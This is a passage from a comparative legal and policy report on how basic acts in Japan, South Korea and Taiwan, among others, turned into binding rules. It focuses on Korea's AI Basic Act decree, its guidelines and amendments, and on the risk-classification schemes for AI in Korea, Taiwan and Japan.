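The surveillance powers in the same package may explain part of the delay. Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026) reported concerns that monitoring communications in peacetime could violate the constitution's guarantee of secrecy. A law limited to incident reports would not have raised that concern. The new duties did not end the attacks, and in November 2026 the government announced an emergency package after breaches at dozens of companies and agencies, according to Associated Press' *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks* (2026).

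### South Korea's emissions market

South Korea's Framework Act on Low Carbon, Green Growth became law in January 2010 and took effect that April. President Lee Myung-bak had made green growth a central policy, and a presidential committee on it already existed. The act gave the committee a statutory basis, much as the AI Basic Act later did for the national AI committee. The 2010 act also required a national strategy and five-year plans.

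Like the AI Basic Act, it combined binding duties with provisions that only authorized the government to act. Large emitters had to report their greenhouse gases and meet targets set with the government, and could face fines of up to 10 million won. The first targets applied in 2012. Article 46 allowed the government to introduce a more ambitious measure, a market in emission permits, but left its design to a separate statute.

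The National Assembly passed that statute in May 2012, a little over two years after the basic act. The government planned to open the market in 2013 but postponed it after industry objected. When the market opened in January 2015, five years after the basic act, about 525 companies needed a permit for every tonne they emitted. Companies that fell short faced a penalty of up to three times the market price.

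South Korea adopted binding climate rules without a disaster or court ruling to prompt them. The president wanted the country to lead on climate policy, the government had pledged internationally in 2009 to cut emissions, and Korean officials could study the carbon market the EU had run since 2005.

In 2021 the National Assembly replaced the 2010 act with a framework act on carbon neutrality, which set a minimum emissions cut for 2030 and the goal of carbon neutrality by 2050. Young climate activists had already filed a constitutional complaint in 2020, and others followed. On 29 August 2024 the Constitutional Court held that the new act violated the constitution because it contained no targets for 2031 to 2049, which shifted too much of the burden to the future. The court let the 2030 target stand and required the legislature to add the missing targets by 28 February 2026. The ruling would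 affect companies only through later laws.

### Taiwan's communications laws

Taiwan passed its Communications Fundamental Act, in force since January 2004, in response to the merging of telephone, television and internet services. The act directed the government to treat different transmission technologies alike and to interpret communications rules so that they would not obstruct new services. Article 11 of the AI Fundamental Act has a similar rule. The older act also called for an independent regulator, the National Communications Commission, which opened in February 2006.

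The basic act gave the government two years from the commission's creation to bring the communications laws into line with the act's principles. That deadline passed in early 2008. The commission had drafted a single statute in 2007 to replace the separate telecommunications and broadcasting acts, but it never became law. A package of five "convergence" bills failed after a change of government in 2016. Of two bills submitted in 2017, only the Telecommunications Management Act passed, in May 2019. It took effect in July 2020, sixteen and a half years after the basic act.

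Broadcasting still has its own older statutes, and Taiwan has no general law on online platforms. In 2022 the commission published a draft modelled partly on the EU's Digital Services Act, then shelved it when critics called it a threat to free speech. The telecommunications act probably passed more easily because it made market entry simpler for companies and hardly regulated content.

The old statutes stayed in force during those years, so companies continued to work under laws written for separate industries. The basic act provided no consequence for the government for missing the deadline.

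### AI laws in Peru and Canada

Peru passed its AI law in July 2023. The short statute promotes AI for economic and social development and states principles such as privacy and risk-based security. The government adopted the implementing regulation on 9 September 2025, which took effect on 22 January 2026, the same day as South Korea's AI Basic Act. Park counts Peru among the countries with a general AI regime, but for two and a half years Peru had little more than the principles. The regulation separates prohibited from high-risk uses, which the statute did not do. It was a decree and did not involve a second vote in Congress, so the delay arose within the executive.

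Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was part of Bill C-27, which the government introduced in June 2022. With duties for companies and heavy penalties, it was closer to a regulatory statute than to a basic act. But most of the duties applied to "high-impact systems", and the bill left the definition to future regulations. Critics objected that members of parliament could not tell what they were voting on. In late 2023 the minister responded by proposing a list of covered uses.

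The bill was still in committee when parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, which ended all pending bills. Its vague drafting had given opponents a good argument and used up time, but was not the direct cause of its failure. According to Park, South Korea took the term "high-impact AI" from the bill. The Korean statute lists the areas the term covers, so the legislature avoided the worst of the problems that vague drafting caused in Canada.

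### The delays compared

The table counts from the date each basic act became law. For pollution, it shows the first follow-up laws and the nationwide ones separately.

| Basic act | Follow-up rules | Years until adopted | Years until duties applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Japan: pollution (1967)** | Air and noise laws of 1968 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| | Fourteen laws of 1970 | 3.4 | 3.9 for the main air and water controls |
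| **Japan: environment (1993)** | Environmental Impact Assessment Act | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| **Japan: cybersecurity (2014)** | Active cyber defence laws | 10.5 | 11.9 |
| **South Korea: green growth (2010)** | Emissions trading act | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| **Taiwan: communications (2004)** | Telecommunications Management Act | 15.4 | 16.5 |
| **Peru: AI (2023)** | Regulation by decree | 2.2 | 2.6 at the earliest |
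| **Canada: AI (bill of 2022)** | None; the bill lapsed after 2.6 years | – | – |

South Korea's AI Basic Act would have a figure of 1.0 in the last column, counted from its promulgation in January 2025. This is quicker than every case in the table, even though the government is holding back fines. The National Assembly achieved this by writing the duties into the act itself. The emissions targets of 2012 also came sooner than the emissions market because the 2010 act already provided for them. Speed may therefore depend more on how much a legislature settles in the first statute than on anything that happens afterwards.

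### What turned principles into duties

**Public disasters.** Pollution is the best example of harm leading to law, but fourteen years passed between the first report of Minamata disease and the Pollution Diet. The suffering became a political problem for the government only when newspapers covered it, victims sued and city voters turned away from the ruling party. In cybersecurity, attacks supported a decision the government had largely made for strategic reasons. The laws on impact assessment and emissions trading passed without a disaster. A disaster can speed up legislation only if people know about it and can blame somebody for it.

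None of the binding rules in the table resulted from a court order. The judgments in Japan's four big pollution cases came between 1971 and 1973, after the Diet had acted. But the pending cases drew attention to the victims, and in March 1970 the president of the Supreme Court told judges that traditional methods of interpretation were no longer enough for such disputes, so companies could expect to lose. In the Korean climate case, the complainants could point to a gap between a long-term goal and the targets in a statute, and they could rely on a constitutional right to a healthy environment. The three AI acts contain no comparable numbers to challenge.

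Of the earlier basic acts compared here, only Taiwan's communications act set a clear deadline for revising other laws, and the government missed it by more than eleven years. Taiwan's ministries delivered their AI impact assessments on time, but a ministry can finish a report by itself, whereas a new statute needs the cabinet and a majority in the legislature. The AI Fundamental Act's deadline of January 2028 covers both statutes and administrative measures, so regulators will probably revise their own measures before the statutes are revised.

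Support from the head of government seems to matter more than a strong ministry. Japan's health ministry led the work on pollution in the 1960s but could not overcome the resistance of other ministries. The bills advanced when the prime minister took charge and assigned a trusted minister, Sadanori Yamanaka, to get them passed. Korea's green growth policy had the president's support from the start. Taiwan's communications regulator had expertise and independence and could draft bills, but it could not get them through the cabinet and legislature. This reasoning could be circular, though, because a leader's commitment is easiest to recognise once the law has passed.

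Foreign examples or pressure played some part in all the Japanese and Korean cases. But a foreign model doesn't guarantee success, since Taiwan's failed platform bill also followed a European one. Foreign influence now tends to push AI law towards lighter rules. Park notes that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the EU's rules for high-risk AI by up to 16 months, and that the American government has tried to stop individual states from regulating AI.

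The candidate causes leave out a recurring factor, a change in industry's position. Japanese business leaders dropped their opposition to the fourteen pollution bills shortly before the 1970 session because they judged that they could still protect their interests in the details. Business was divided in 1997. In South Korea, companies accepted the emissions market after gaining two more years. In each case, governments legislated when the affected companies were no longer united in opposition or could get something in return.

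Japan's impact assessments were based on a non-binding Cabinet decision for fifteen years, and its infrastructure operators relied on voluntary cooperation for almost twelve. In both areas the government eventually concluded that guidance was not enough. By then officials knew which parts of the procedure developers had been able to avoid, which helped them write the law. Binding rules could likewise replace Japan's AI guidelines, but these two cases are weak evidence of how likely that is, since many other voluntary schemes have presumably stayed voluntary.

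### How far the comparison holds for AI

Seven cases are too few to estimate how long a basic act typically takes to lead to binding rules, or how likely it is to do so. The selection also leans towards success, because people write histories of basic acts that led to something. The Basic Environment Act was already Japan's thirteenth basic act, and those that produced only plans and annual reports are easy to overlook. The causes also overlap too much to separate with so few examples. In 1970, Japan had lawsuits, smog, an energetic opposition and American pressure all at once. The cases can rule out a few simple claims, such as that a deadline is enough to produce binding rules or that a disaster is necessary.

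Pollution was in some ways easier to regulate than AI. Inspectors could measure sulphur at a chimney, and the factory stood in a known place under a local authority's control. Lawmakers could write a limit as a number and keep it for years. An unfair decision by a hiring system is harder to detect, and the person affected often doesn't know that AI was involved. The developer may be abroad, while the business using the system is at home. It is also harder to say who should fix the problem, as Park's criticism of the Korean duties on "operators" showed.

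Telecoms regulators have also had the advantage that the state can attach conditions before a service starts, because operators need frequencies, numbers or a registration. Nobody needs a licence to release an AI model in any of the three countries. But banks, hospitals and carmakers need permission for much of what they do, so sector regulators can control how those businesses use AI without waiting for a new general law.

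Cybersecurity is probably the closest parallel to AI. The technology changes quickly, much of the threat comes from abroad, and the government depends on companies to report what has gone wrong. Japan took almost twelve years to make these reports compulsory. A similar delay for AI would be much more serious, since models can change more in one year than pollution controls did in ten. Governments may react faster this time because AI changes so quickly. But like the Japanese government in 1967, they also have a motive to hold back, because they are counting on growth from the industry they might regulate.

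## How decrees, notices and guidelines fill in the statute, and change it

South Korea's lawmakers knew their AI law was unfinished when they passed it. Park recounts that in December 2024 the chair of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee argued for adopting the bill first and fixing it later. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) then had thirteen months to write the implementing rules. The rules filled gaps in the act and also changed which companies it covers.

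### From draft to decree in South Korea

MSIT launched a task force of about 80 experts on 15 January 2025, six days before the act was promulgated, and divided the five guidelines among its agencies. The National Information Society Agency (NIA) took the guideline on which systems are high-impact. The TTA, a telecommunications standards body, took the guidelines on transparency and on the duties of high-impact operators. The AI Safety Institute took the one on the most advanced systems, and KISDI, a policy institute, took the one on impact assessments.

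The ministry missed its June 2025 target. It presented a draft decree on 8 September and published a fuller package, with draft notices and guidelines, on 17 September. Calls for more time had already begun. In April, Hwang Jeong-a, one of the few former scientists on the National Assembly's science committee, had proposed a bill to postpone the act by three years, but the committee did not support it. The National Human Rights Commission objected to any postponement.

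The formal consultation on the decree ran for 40 days from 12 November. On 24 December, two days after it closed, the ministry announced that it would adopt the decree without major changes (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). It refused to suspend the duties on companies but promised to apply them flexibly. Two days is very little time to weigh the comments, though the ministry had heard some of the main objections earlier. In October the Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and OpenAI among others, had asked it to clarify which duties fall on developers and which on the businesses that deploy their systems. The government issued the decree on 21 January 2026, and it took effect with the act the next day.

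Four of its articles matter most to companies. Article 23 covers notices and labels, and Article 24 sets the compute threshold for advanced systems. Article 27 exempts makers of digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships from some or all high-impact duties if they comply with the law for their sector. Article 29 lists the foreign companies that need a local representative. Published summaries of the decree don't always agree. The law firm Shin & Kim gives three tests for Article 29, while Park lists a fourth, a previous fine under the act.

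The statute also calls for ministry notices on the safety of advanced systems and the duties of high-impact operators. Article 34 only allows the minister to "recommend" that companies follow the notice on high-impact operators, so that notice is closer to a guideline than to a decree, whatever its formal rank.

The decree already stretches the wording of the act on transparency. The act requires advance notice, and the decree allows this notice to appear on the packaging, in the terms of use or on a sign in the shop. Park doubts that such a general disclosure satisfies the act. The decree is stricter on labels. A company that marks AI output in a form only machines can read must add at least one visible or audible notice. The chair of the Assembly's science committee told MSIT to put this requirement in the decree, although the Assembly could have put it in the act.

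### Who must protect whom

Park's main criticism concerns a larger change. The duties in the EU's AI Act, including those of deployers (businesses that use an AI system), protect the people the system affects. The Korean act covers developers and also operators that provide products or services "by use of" somebody else's AI. Most readers took these operators to be deployers, such as a bank that screens loan applications with software it has bought.

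MSIT read the definition differently. Its guideline on high-impact AI puts the weight on "provides" and not on "by use of". A company that only uses AI in its own work, or sells something it made with the help of AI, is then not an operator at all. It is a user, because it receives an AI product from someone else. The duties fall on the companies further up the chain, which develop the system or resell it. Park illustrates the result with hiring software:

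| | EU's AI Act | Korean act as MSIT reads it |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer of the software** | Main duties | Full duties |
| **Start-up that resells it unchanged** | Light duties | Full duties |
| **Company that hires with it** | Duties as deployer | Protected as a user |
| **Job applicant** | Protected | Neither operator nor user |

The applicant, whom the system may harm most, has the weakest position. The act's only provision for such people is the non-binding impact assessment. Hospital patients and railway passengers are in the same position, while the hospital and the railway company count as users.

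The National Assembly also contributed to this by writing "users" into the duties on notices, labels and protection plans, which Park calls a legislative mistake. But deployers would still have had to manage the risks of the systems they used if they had remained operators. MSIT's reading moved them from that group to the one the act protects. Park says the resulting law resembles the regulation of a public utility more than the control of a dangerous technology.

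Park traces this partly to the ministry's history. The division in charge of AI descends from a postal agency that became the telecommunications regulator. Telecoms law protects business customers as well as households, because a customer may depend on a single network. AI developers rarely have such power over their customers. A start-up that sells hiring software to a large employer is more likely to be the weaker party, and an ordinary contract can protect the employer. The inherited outlook may have played a part, but Park's simpler explanation is that MSIT did not want the high-impact duties to reach companies in almost every industry, as they would have if deployers had been operators.

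Not all the duties suited the companies that now had them. Under the guidelines, developers should monitor a system in real time, collect feedback from users and train the people who run it, although a developer often loses contact with a system after selling it. Developers should also pass information to the companies that build on their work, but the developer of an open-weight model, which anybody can download, may not know who those companies are. Resellers are supposed to assess how a product will affect people's basic rights before they know how their customers will use it. The guidelines do not settle whether a general-purpose model counts as high-impact when a customer puts it to a high-impact use.

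The ministry tried to soften the effect on the public. Its guideline on operators' duties recommends that protection plans take account of affected people who are not the users. As Park points out, the statute gives no basis for this recommendation, so a company can ignore it without breaking any rule.

Guidelines also do not bind the courts. Park thinks the more natural reading of "by use of" covers deployers, both because of the wording and because the Assembly modelled the act on the EU's. If a court agreed, employers and hospitals would have been operators since January 2026, contrary to the official advice.

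Park's views have influence in government. Item 34 of the national AI committee's action plan of February 2026 criticises the rules for lacking clarity, fairness, enforceability and consistency with other countries, and orders MSIT to correct them. The plan also requires the ministry to amend the act so that it protects affected persons and divides duties clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. This is not independent support for Park's argument, because Park belongs to one of the committee's divisions and chaired the academic subcommittee whose draft served as the prototype for Item 34. But it does show that the president's own committee rejected central parts of the ministry's approach about a month after the rules took effect.

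### The charge that the decree weakens the act

Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, objects to the same rules for a different reason. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Min argues that the September 2025 draft delayed the act's consequences and shrank its reach. Min cites ministry documents that describe the grace period for fines as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

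The complaint about reach is that the decree added no new areas to the statute's list of high-impact uses, though it could have, and set the compute threshold at ten times the EU's figure. (Min gives the threshold as operations per second, but the decree counts total operations used in training.) The decree also required only large foreign companies to appoint a representative, and it spared companies that use AI from separate measures if the developer had already met its obligations. Min concludes that meaningful oversight will have to come from South Korea's data protection law, which has an established enforcement agency.

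MSIT changed little between the draft and the final decree, so most of this criticism still applies. However, Min overstates the case in calling the high-impact list "effectively frozen", because the government can add to it by decree at any time. The prediction of a multi-year grace period has not come true so far, as the ministry has promised only "at least" one year.

In a press release on the day the act took effect, MSIT named "minimum necessary regulation" as its principle and stressed that the act keeps obligations and sanctions to a minimum while supporting industry. The disagreement is therefore about whether light rules are a fault, and Min and Park differ on this. Min sees an empty shell that burdens almost nobody, while Park sees real burdens on developers and small resellers and wants to remove many of them, leaving the protection of citizens to sector-specific laws. A job applicant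 would gain from Park's proposal only if the labour authorities then wrote rules on hiring software.

### Taiwan's two-year review

Article 18 of Taiwan's AI Fundamental Act requires the revision of existing law by January 2028. A Baker McKenzie client note written before the act took effect listed this as the last of several steps. Under that schedule, risk assessments of the government's own AI were due after six months and rules for its use of AI after twelve. The dates the premier gave agencies in May 2026 roughly match these two deadlines, so the premier was probably restating an existing timetable.

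Progress on the last step is hard to measure because there seems to be no public list of the laws that ministries think conflict with the act, and no count of those they have revised. Regulators need the risk framework first, and it came in July 2026, although the Ministry of Digital Affairs had aimed for the first quarter. The law firm expected many new rules in finance, health, employment and consumer protection within the two years. With thirteen of the twenty-four months left, regulators could still issue their own measures in time, but any bill would have to reach the legislature soon.

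Article 18 lets Taiwanese officials fill gaps by interpretation in the meantime, much as MSIT did. The deadline obliges them to turn these interpretations into written law, whereas MSIT has no deadline for replacing its guidelines.

### Japan's guidelines for companies

Japan has no binding rules under its AI Promotion Act that a guideline could distort. The government issued the guideline that Article 13 calls for on 19 December 2025. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, the guideline asks companies to follow five principles:

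- manage AI through governance of the whole organisation
- be transparent enough to earn the trust of those concerned
- ensure adequate safety
- keep the business running securely
- take account of stakeholders, given how much AI innovation depends on data

These are broad enough for almost any company to claim that it follows them. More detailed advice comes from Japan's voluntary AI Business Guidelines, which the economy and communications ministries first issued in April 2024, before the act existed, and updated to version 1.2 in March 2026. The guidelines address developers, providers and business users of AI separately, a distinction that South Korea's binding statute left out.

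The ministries can revise such a text without a vote in the Diet, which helps when the technology changes every few months, but companies have less say over the result. The act's scope also rests partly on statements outside the act. The act does not mention foreign companies, but Chambers notes that discussions in the Diet made clear the government expects it to apply to them. Misreading a Japanese guideline cannot lead to a fine, so the stakes are lower than in South Korea.

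### South Korea returns to the statute

In late March 2026, two months after the act took effect, MSIT began work on an amendment by setting up a study group of 50 people, with sections for legal scholars, industry and civil society. A smaller working group began drafting article by article in September, as ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (2026) reported. Where the sections disagree sharply, the drafters are considering two or more versions of the same article. They are also looking at AI agents and at AI in robots and other machines. The ministry planned to propose its reforms in the fourth quarter, but by early December it had apparently not published a bill.

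The NIA is doing the staff work for this amendment. It also drafted the government's original bill and worked on the guideline that took deployers out of the act's scope. It knows the problems well, but it is revising its own earlier choices.

Members of the National Assembly filed nine bills to amend the act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, without waiting for the ministry. By 7 August, seven were before the science committee and two were open for public comment. The table shows the eight that *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes.

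| Proposed change | Party of lead sponsor |
|---|---|
| Operators must limit in advance what an AI agent may do and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems | Democratic Party |
| Public bodies must carry out security reviews, control access and prevent data leaks when they use AI | Democratic Party |
| Companies may in principle train AI on data that is not personal data | Democratic Party |
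| No label needed where AI only helped with simple editing, such as colour correction | Democratic Party |
| Developers mark output for machines, and service companies label it for people | People Power Party |
| The state may designate and manage high-risk models | People Power Party |
| AI that strongly influences how employers assign and manage workers counts as high-impact | Progressive Party |
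| Children and teenagers join the groups that need special protection | Not named |

Some of the eight bills add duties and others remove them, and the ruling Democratic Party has sponsored both kinds. The People Power Party's labelling bill comes closest to addressing Park's criticism, because it gives developers and service companies different tasks. None of the eight, as 안 describes them, would replace "users" with "affected persons" throughout the act or settle whether deployers are operators. Those changes probably have to come from MSIT's own bill.

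Changes that help industry have moved faster. After the amendments of January and July 2026, Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (2026) reported in October on another amendment, which requires training data built with government money to be available through a public data hub. These measures are easier to agree on because they benefit companies and place the work on public bodies. Responsibility for a hiring system is harder to agree on because assigning it determines which companies will bear the cost.

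Companies still want that choice made. In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries proposed 19 changes, objecting that AI used only within a company faces the same rules as AI for customers, according to Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (2026). MSIT's guideline already exempts much internal use, so the request suggests that big companies do not find a guideline reassuring enough. On 16 November, almost ten months after the act took effect, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, told an audience in Seoul that it was still unclear who had to manage which AI systems. ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (2026) reports that Kang also found the procedures inadequate for compensating people when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident.

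### Existing laws before new ones

On 6 November 2026 the national AI committee adopted a framework for future AI legislation. Under the framework, if the AI Basic Act or another existing law can deal with a problem, ministries should amend that law or its implementing rules rather than write a new one. The committee made exceptions for defence and national security, because the AI Basic Act does not cover them, and left room for a separate law on data centres. It aims to clarify existing standards for companies before adding duties. But the government promises to legislate quickly where misuse of AI endangers people's lives or basic rights and existing law is not enough.

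The committee was reacting to a sharp rise in bills that mentioned AI. Members and ministries introduced 477 in the 29 months to 19 October 2026, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's full four years (김, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, 2026). The committee's vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said the framework would make the rules predictable for companies and reassure the public (전자신문, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*, 2026).

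The framework guides ministries, and the committee plans to check that they follow it. But the framework does not bind members of the National Assembly, who introduce most bills. Park cites an OECD figure that only 6 per cent of South Korea's statutes formally start with the executive. Ministries often ask a friendly lawmaker to introduce a bill for them, which avoids the impact assessment that a government bill needs. The principle will have most effect if the committee also monitors the bills that ministries promote through lawmakers.

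The principle of amending existing laws first faced a test within weeks. On 30 November, a study group for the media and communications regulator presented its plan for a separate law to protect users of AI services. The law would restrict chatbot designs that encourage emotional dependence, let users stop an AI agent at once, and tie fines to a company's revenue. Kwon Eun-jung, the law professor who leads the group, argued that scattered legislation burdens companies without protecting people properly and that one unified set of rules is better. 서 (2026), in *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽⋯챗봇 과몰입 막고 에이전트 통제권 보장*, reports that industry representatives feared overlapping rules. The regulator had announced the project in September, before the committee adopted its framework. If the project goes ahead as a separate statute, the principle will not have prevented one of the first large proposals it applied to.

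### What belongs in the statute

There is a strong case for leaving details that date quickly, such as South Korea's compute threshold, to decrees and guidelines. Park argues that the threshold needs rethinking because it counts only the computation used in training, while models now gain much of their ability from the computation they use while answering. The threshold is set by decree, so the government can change it without the Assembly's approval. Methods for marking AI-generated images are also still developing, and a statute that prescribed one could soon be out of date.

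Rules on who must protect whom do not become outdated when a new model appears, and companies need them before they sign contracts or design products. Park accepts that rules on AI should be flexible but would get the flexibility from technical standards. The statute would name the responsible company and the people it must protect, and industry standards would describe how to protect them. The EU plans to work this way, with a code of practice for general-purpose models and technical standards for high-risk systems. The Korean media regulator's study group proposes a similar split. The law would set out users' rights and companies' minimum duties, while government-approved industry codes would cover matters such as how to check a user's age.

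MSIT could reply that it had little choice, because the Assembly had passed a text with errors and a fixed starting date, and would not postpone the act. Amending the act in 2025 might have reopened the whole bargain between industry and civic groups, and in Canada a bill had died while lawmakers argued over definitions. Using guidelines as a temporary repair was defensible, and thousands of companies could at least learn from them that they probably had no high-impact duties.

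This use of guidelines is harder to defend as a permanent arrangement. The ministry can withdraw a guideline as easily as it issued it, and a company that relied on one has no guarantee that a court will read the act the same way. The people who lost protection also had less influence over a guideline than they would have had over a bill, which needs a public vote. So far these questions have stayed out of court because MSIT is not imposing fines during the grace period. Once it starts, in late January 2027 at the earliest, a developer or reseller could contest a fine by arguing that the duty belonged to its customer.

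## How AI systems are sorted by risk

Special rules for risky AI apply only after somebody has decided which systems are risky. In South Korea, the company that offers a system decides first, using the statute's list of areas. Taiwan leaves the decision to sector regulators, who follow a method set by the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA). Japan's AI Promotion Act has no risk classes, so businesses judge for themselves how much care a system needs.

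### South Korea's two-step test

The AI Basic Act defines high-impact AI by its area of use and its possible effect on people. Lee Keun-woo, a lawyer at the Korean firm Hwawoo, counts ten areas in the column *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026):

- energy supply
- production of drinking water
- health care
- medical devices
- nuclear facilities
- analysis of biometric data for criminal investigations or arrests
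- hiring, loan screening and other judgements that significantly affect a person's rights or duties
- the main operation of transport systems
- decisions by public bodies about public services
- assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary education

Whether an AI system falls in a listed area depends on how it is used, whatever industry the company belongs to. Lee Keun-woo points out that a car-parts maker that screens job applicants with AI is using it in a listed area. But if the company bought the software, the duties would fall on the seller under the Ministry of Science and ICT's (MSIT's) reading of the act.

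The second step is to decide whether the effect is significant. Under MSIT's guideline, this depends on how far the risk reaches, how severe it is, how often harm might occur, what happens if the system malfunctions, and how much people actually take part in the decision. The statutory definition already requires a significant effect or a danger to life, safety or basic rights, so the guideline mainly explains how to judge this. Eichen, in an analysis for the privacy association IAPP, instead treats the step as the ministry's addition, on the grounds that the statute seems to cover all AI in the listed areas. MSIT revised the guideline on 29 January 2026, a week after publishing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples*.

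The criteria also vary by area. For a medical device, the risk category depends on its class under the Digital Medical Products Act. For judgements about individuals, the company asks whether life or safety is at stake, whether the decision significantly changes someone's rights, and whether the harm can be undone.

Human involvement affects whether a system counts as high-impact in most areas, though not all. Eichen explains that a system is generally not high-impact if a person with the authority to decide properly examines the AI's output and makes the final decision. If the person merely approves what the system suggests, it probably is. Lee Keun-woo warns companies not to rely on a signature. A screen that gives the employee only an "approve" button creates evidence that the review was a formality. *AI가 내 주담대 심사한다면* (이데일리, 2026) describes a proposal on mortgages that is likewise based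 on the AI's actual influence on the decision rather than on who approves it last.

This test is sensible but would be hard for an outsider to apply. A loan officer who overrules the model once in a thousand cases may be careless, or may have a very good model. The company has the records that could settle this, but it also has an incentive to conclude that its own review is thorough.

### Why the list stayed at ten

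MSIT could have added to the ten statutory areas by decree, but its draft added none, as the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min complained. Lee Keun-woo still listed only those ten in August 2026. The decree amendment the ministry proposed in May dealt with other matters, such as public procurement and groups who have difficulty using AI.

A short list keeps the number of regulated companies down, but this one covers more than it appears to. The entry for hiring and loan screening includes similar judgements, and Lee Keun-woo thinks it could cover promotions and insurance underwriting. Kang Ji-won, the lawyer who criticised the act at a Seoul seminar in November 2026, considers it unclear whether the list extends to setting insurance premiums, automated investing or personnel decisions other than hiring. According to ZDNet Korea, Kang wanted a definition precise enough for companies to predict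 whether a use counts as high-impact, and did not ask for all of these uses to be included. A decree that expressly included or excluded insurance would have given insurers an answer. MSIT added nothing to the list, which avoided a political argument over new areas but left each company's lawyers to work out what the existing entries cover.

### The company's own review and MSIT's confirmation

Article 33 of the act requires operators to check whether a system is high-impact before they offer it. A company that decides its system is not high-impact should still record which areas it compared and why it found the effect insignificant. Otherwise, as Lee Keun-woo notes, it cannot prove that it carried out the review.

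A company that remains unsure can ask MSIT for confirmation through an online procedure, which the ministry opened on the day the act took effect. The ministry instructs companies to reach their own view first and to apply only if they need further confirmation. Applicants submit a product description and an outline of the training data, among other documents. The reply can take a long time and the ministry can extend the period, so Lee Keun-woo advises companies to allow for this in their launch schedules. MSIT and its partner agencies also run a free support desk, but its staff do not decide whether a system is high-impact.

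Even a favourable reply from the ministry offers limited protection because, according to Eichen, it is administrative guidance that does not bind a court. A company told "no" could presumably show that it acted in good faith, but a judge in a dispute with a customer could still disagree with the ministry.

### Taiwan's framework

MODA had planned to issue its risk framework in the first quarter of 2026, but in March it was still sending a draft to the Executive Yuan. Version 1.0 came out on 7 July and took effect immediately, Taiwan's Central News Agency reported. By then, almost six months of the two years allowed for revising existing laws had passed.

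The framework covers civilian AI but not military systems. It gives sector regulators four steps: list the uses of AI in their field, identify the risks, assess them and respond. In the first step, a regulator describes each use, the technology and the people concerned, including developers, deployers, end users and third parties affected by the system, such as job applicants.

For the second step, MODA provides a table of 20 types of risk in three categories:

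| Category | Types of risk |
|---|---|
| **Design flaws in the AI system** | Security holes; opacity; behaviour that departs from human intentions; dangerous capabilities; breaches of privacy; infringement of intellectual property; discrimination; false or misleading output |
| **Problems in operation and human use** | Over-reliance; loss of human autonomy; illegal content; fraud and deepfakes; cyberattacks; AI agents that exceed their authority |
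| **Effects on society and the environment** | Distorted competition between companies or states; concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; damage to the value of human creative work; environmental harm; manipulation of public debate |

These categories describe where harm comes from and do not rank, for example, a privacy breach above or below a cyberattack. MODA will review the table regularly, and regulators should also watch for risks it does not yet list.

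The third step produces the only legal distinction, between high-risk applications and all others. An application is high-risk if it could seriously harm national security, fundamental rights, life, property, social order or the environment, even if it has not yet harmed anyone. When assessing this, regulators must disregard any protection from existing laws, administrative measures or technical safeguards, and should consider how vulnerable disadvantaged groups are.

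This differs sharply from the Korean test, in which real human review can keep a system out of the high-impact category. MODA does not list human review among the protections to disregard, but its rule that regulators judge an application by its own objective characteristics suggests that they should disregard human review too. A Taiwanese regulator would probably classify a dangerous system as high-risk first and then consider whether the human review is good enough.

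Taken literally, the test is broad. MODA's examples of serious harm include data centres whose electricity use affects the national emissions target, and generative AI trained without permission on creative work until its creators lose their main income. The ministry says these are only examples and do not replace case-by-case judgement. A broad high-risk category is also less burdensome than it would be in South Korea, because a high-risk finding under Taiwan's act itself leads only to warnings and rules on liability and compensation. Regulators can restrict or ban an application if it threatens to cause the harms listed in Article 5 of the act and current technology cannot control the risk.

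Regulators who cannot decide may tick "hard to judge". They must then collect data and opinions on the application and reassess it in the next round. The option is reasonable for a new technology, but a cautious official could use it to postpone an unpopular decision.

### What Taiwan's regulators must do next

In the fourth step, regulators grade how well existing measures address each risk, as sufficient, partial, insufficient or absent, and then plan how to fill the gaps. They can help an industry write its own code and favour companies that follow it when awarding public contracts. They can demand information or labels, or require an impact assessment, an outside audit or a permit before a system goes into use. They may combine these measures in any order.

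MODA also wants them to weigh what society loses if it does not adopt AI. The form includes a question about whether a proposed measure might hinder innovation. That fits the ministry's stated preference for support and guidance over restriction, and it gives businesses an official argument against almost any new rule.

A regulator has to assess each use of AI separately against all 20 types of risk. A financial regulator examining loan scoring, fraud detection and customer chatbots would therefore have to complete three assessments. MODA set no deadline for finishing the first round.

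Taiwan's risk classification framework binds only the regulators for now, according to Tseng and Cheng in *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework*. In *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework*, Tseng lists new statutes among the options for limiting high-risk uses, since a regulator may lack the power to limit them.

No sector regulator appears to have issued rules under the framework by early December 2026. The law firm MoFo includes the framework in its undated list of Taiwan's AI rules but names no sector rule based on it. MODA's *數位發展部116年度施政計畫*, the ministry's work plan for 2027, still includes reviewing and adapting the rules on AI in key fields. Meanwhile, companies that use AI must still follow the Personal Data Protection Act and the Employment Service Act, as MODA stressed in its human rights report.

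### Japan's guidelines without classes

Japan's voluntary AI Business Guidelines also take a risk-based approach, but without a list, a threshold or official risk classes. Each business estimates how serious and how likely the possible harm is, and matches its precautions to the result. A shop that forecasts its stock with AI can do very little, while a hospital that uses AI for diagnoses should do much more.

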